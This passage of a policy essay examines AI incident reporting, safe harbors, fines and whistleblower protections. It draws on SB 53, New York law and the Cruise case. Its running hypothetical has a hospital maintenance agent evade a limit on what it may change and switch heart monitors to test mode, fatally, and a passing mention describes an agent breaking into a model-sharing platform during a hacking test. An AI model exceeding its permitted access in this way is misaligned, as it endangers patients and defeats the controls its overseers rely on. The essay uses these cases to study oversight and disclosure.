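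| SB 53, staff disclosures | Employees who work on the risk of such incidents | Retaliation by the employer | Disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority or the company | Whoever receives it; state copies are exempt from public-records requests |
| Patient safety privilege | Hospitals and other care providers | Use of the analysis in most legal proceedings | Analyzing errors for a patient safety organization | The provider and the organization | Mostly those two; others can get versions that identify nobody |
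| December 2026 memo | Companies that volunteer information on cyber threats | Liability arising from the report, as agencies propose | Voluntary reports in good faith | Federal agencies | For the agencies to settle |

### Two reports of the same death

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, running on a frontier model, to schedule equipment maintenance. One night the agent gets around a limit on what it may change and puts a ward's heart monitors into test mode. An alarm fails to sound and a patient dies. Three weeks earlier, an engineer at the developer saw the agent get around the same limit in a test. She recommended withdrawing the agent, but her manager decided to wait for the next release.

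In the first version of the story, the developer reports the death the next day and includes the engineer's warning. In the second, it reports just as quickly and describes the agent's actions accurately, but leaves out the warning.

SB 53 would treat the two companies almost alike. The death would probably count as a critical safety incident because the developer had lost control of its model. But the law requires only four things in a report: the date, why the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither company would have to report what it knew beforehand. The second company could plausibly say it had answered every question, much as Cruise waited for officials to ask about the dragging.

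A privilege like the hospitals' would work somewhat better. The first company could write a frank analysis of why the manager had waited, and the patient's family couldn't use it in court. The privilege wouldn't cover the engineer's original warning in either version, because the warning is an ordinary business record. The family's lawyer could demand the warning from the second company, but would first have to suspect that it existed.

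The December memo might not help either company, because it concerns voluntary reports and California requires this one. It also deals mainly with cyber threats.

A regulator could write a rule that rewards only the first company, but it would have to choose the discount carefully. Suppose the fine for the death would be $20 million if nobody knew of the warning and $100 million if the regulator did, because the warning makes the delay look reckless. The regulator halves the fine for any company that reports within three days, but cancels the discount if it later finds that the company left something out.

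The first company pays $50 million. The second pays $10 million if the warning stays hidden and $100 million if it comes out. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, leaving out the warning costs $28 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would leave it out. To make disclosure the less expensive choice with a discount alone, the regulator would have to cut the first company's fine below $28 million. That would forgive nearly three-quarters of the $100 million penalty for ignoring a warning that might have saved the patient's life.

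If the discount stays at half, honesty costs the company less than concealment once the chance of discovery passes about 44 percent. An independent investigation with access to the developer's internal messages could plausibly raise the chance that far. The advance payment that IAPS suggests could also work, but at a 20 percent chance of discovery the company would have to forfeit more than $110 million. These figures are invented, and the real ones would vary a great deal. Even so, a safe harbor seems to need investigators behind it, because without them a company can collect the discount for reporting the harm and still hide the fact that makes it look worst.

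### Protecting the engineer who gave the warning

The engineer can make discovery more likely by telling someone, which takes fewer resources than any investigation. Protecting her also avoids the main drawback of a corporate safe harbor, because it doesn't reduce what the company owes.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the company's response. But the law protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary software engineer who came across the fault might not qualify.

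Her concern might not qualify either. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The engineer had seen an agent evade a limit on maintenance settings three weeks before the death, and she could hardly be sure that this met the standard. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of any law, but the company's decision to wait may not have been illegal.

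RAISE has no whistleblower rules of its own, but New York employees may still be better protected. The state's general whistleblower law covers anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. It also covers individual contractors. In the Cruise case, contractors were the first to see the dragging, and a law limited to employees would not have covered them.

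Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard nationally. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose a violation of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Employers couldn't use confidentiality agreements to take those rights away. In 2024, employees of AI companies had complained publicly that such agreements kept them from raising concerns.

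None of these laws protects the engineer if her report leads the company to close the program and lay everyone off. Closing the program isn't retaliation against her if the company would have closed it no matter who reported the fault. A law could entitle her to severance pay or help finding a new job, but it couldn't reasonably guarantee that a failed program would stay open for her sake. Even good whistleblower protection therefore wouldn't remove all of the fear that critics of shutdowns describe.

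### Whether leniency rewards carelessness

A lighter penalty for a quick report gives a company less reason to prevent the harm. The usual answer is to exclude recklessness, repeated failures and concealment from the safe harbor, as most of the older schemes do in some form. But in the hospital case, the company that ignored a warning has the most useful information to disclose, and it may have been reckless, so its lawyers can't tell whether the safe harbor covers it. They will probably advise it to say as little as possible.

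A legislature can reduce the problem by protecting a company's explanation of an incident rather than the conduct that caused it. Under a privilege like the one hospitals have, a company's frank analysis can't be used as evidence against it in court, but the company still owes compensation if the family can prove its case from the original records. The careless company saves much less from this privilege than it would from a waived fine. The legislature can also offer a fixed discount on fines for honest reporting, as long as the reduced fine is still painful.

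Requiring repairs also helps. The December memo leaves companies responsible for the weaknesses they report, and GovAI wants someone to follow up on developers' plans. If the developer in the example reported its agent's evasion after the test but did nothing for a year, it shouldn't get the same treatment when a patient died. Its own report would be good evidence that it had known about the evasion.

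Insurance might also discourage carelessness, because insurers with good data could charge careless developers more. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurers among the uses of incident reports. But a developer that expected each report to raise its premiums would have another reason not to file, so insurers should probably get industry-wide figures before they get reports that name a company.

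### What victims can still prove

If a privilege kept disclosures out of court, a patient's family suing over an AI agent's change to the monitors' settings would have to prove its case without what may be the only clear account of why the agent made the change. Families face a similar limit with NTSB Board reports, which they can't use in court. Leaving original records outside the privilege helps only if a court can tell which records are original.

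Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of harmful medical incidents. In Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017), a hospital argued that the federal patient safety privilege allowed it to withhold such records because it had placed them in its patient safety system. The state's Supreme Court disagreed because Florida law already required the hospital to create or maintain them. At least in Florida, then, a hospital can't make a required record secret by also sending it to a safety organization.

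For AI developers, the law could name the records that stay outside the privilege: the agent's logs, the system prompt, the versions of the model and its tools, test results, and warnings that staff wrote before the incident. GovAI's recommendation to specify what developers must keep would then help victims as well as investigators, because a family's lawyer would know which records to request.

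The list wouldn't help with knowledge that staff first wrote down during the protected analysis. If the engineer had mentioned the fault to her manager only in conversation, the privileged analysis might contain the only written record of her warning. The family's lawyer could still question her under oath, since a privilege for documents doesn't make the underlying facts secret. A legislature could also let a judge release the analysis when the family has no other way to prove an important fact. That would be fairer to the family but would weaken the promise to the engineer.

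### Confidential reports and other companies

Confidentiality can make a company candid with a regulator without helping its competitors learn from the incident. California's yearly summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so an engineer at another developer may learn, for example, that three models got out of control, but probably not which safeguard failed. GovAI notes that OpenAI told European Union authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that the EU's rules don't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

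The federal government has been even less open. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents their models caused before release. The White House planned to keep the framework private, and some of the companies it had consulted were relying on memory of its contents. Without a copy of the rules, a developer can hardly judge how well a scheme would protect its report.

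NASA removes names from pilots' reports before publishing them. This is harder to do with frontier models because so few companies build them. A description of an agent that broke into a model-sharing platform during a hacking test would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. Removing names is easier for patient safety organizations, which serve thousands of hospitals, but the national database that pools their reports still didn't publish its first figures until 2019, 14 years after the Act.

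Outsiders will often guess which company was involved, so the regulator would do better to concentrate on publishing the cause. Other developers need to know that an agent can get around a certain kind of limit, how to test for it, and which fix worked, but not which manager delayed the release. The regulator could send them a technical warning within days and publish a fuller explanation once they had fixed the fault, since an early description might help an attacker.

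*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats the three tasks in its title as related but distinct, and emphasizes getting timely, usable information to the right people. Developers may well share technical details more readily with one another than with the public. But if they decide among themselves who the right people are, hospitals and other customers may be the last to hear about a fault in an agent they are using.

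### A waived fine and a suspended permit

A safe harbor from fines is worth very little to a robotaxi company, which has far more to lose from a suspension. Waiving all its fines would have saved Cruise only about $2.1 million. A federal promise of leniency wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't bind a state regulator.

A company that fully reports an incident gives the DMV no reason to suspend it for misrepresentation, which was one of the DMV's two grounds for suspending Cruise. The company then has to prove only that its repair works. The DMV can't sensibly promise to leave the company's cars on the road in return for honesty about a danger, because they could still drag another pedestrian.

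The DMV could make that advantage clearer by publishing what a company can expect after a prompt and complete report. It could promise to suspend driving only for the cars or on the roads that the fault affects, where it can identify them, and to review evidence of a repair within a fixed number of days. It could still refuse to let driving resume if the repair was inadequate. Neither promise excuses the harm, and each reduces a company's losses from candor much more than waiving a fine would. A regulator of frontier models could offer the same terms, stopping one agent or one of its tools and leaving the rest of the developer's products running.

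Such terms help a company most when it can repair the fault quickly. They help much less if it does not know how to fix its system or would run out of money before it could. A company in that position has the strongest reason to leave out the most damaging fact, so a regulator is more likely to learn it from an engineer, a contractor or a customer.
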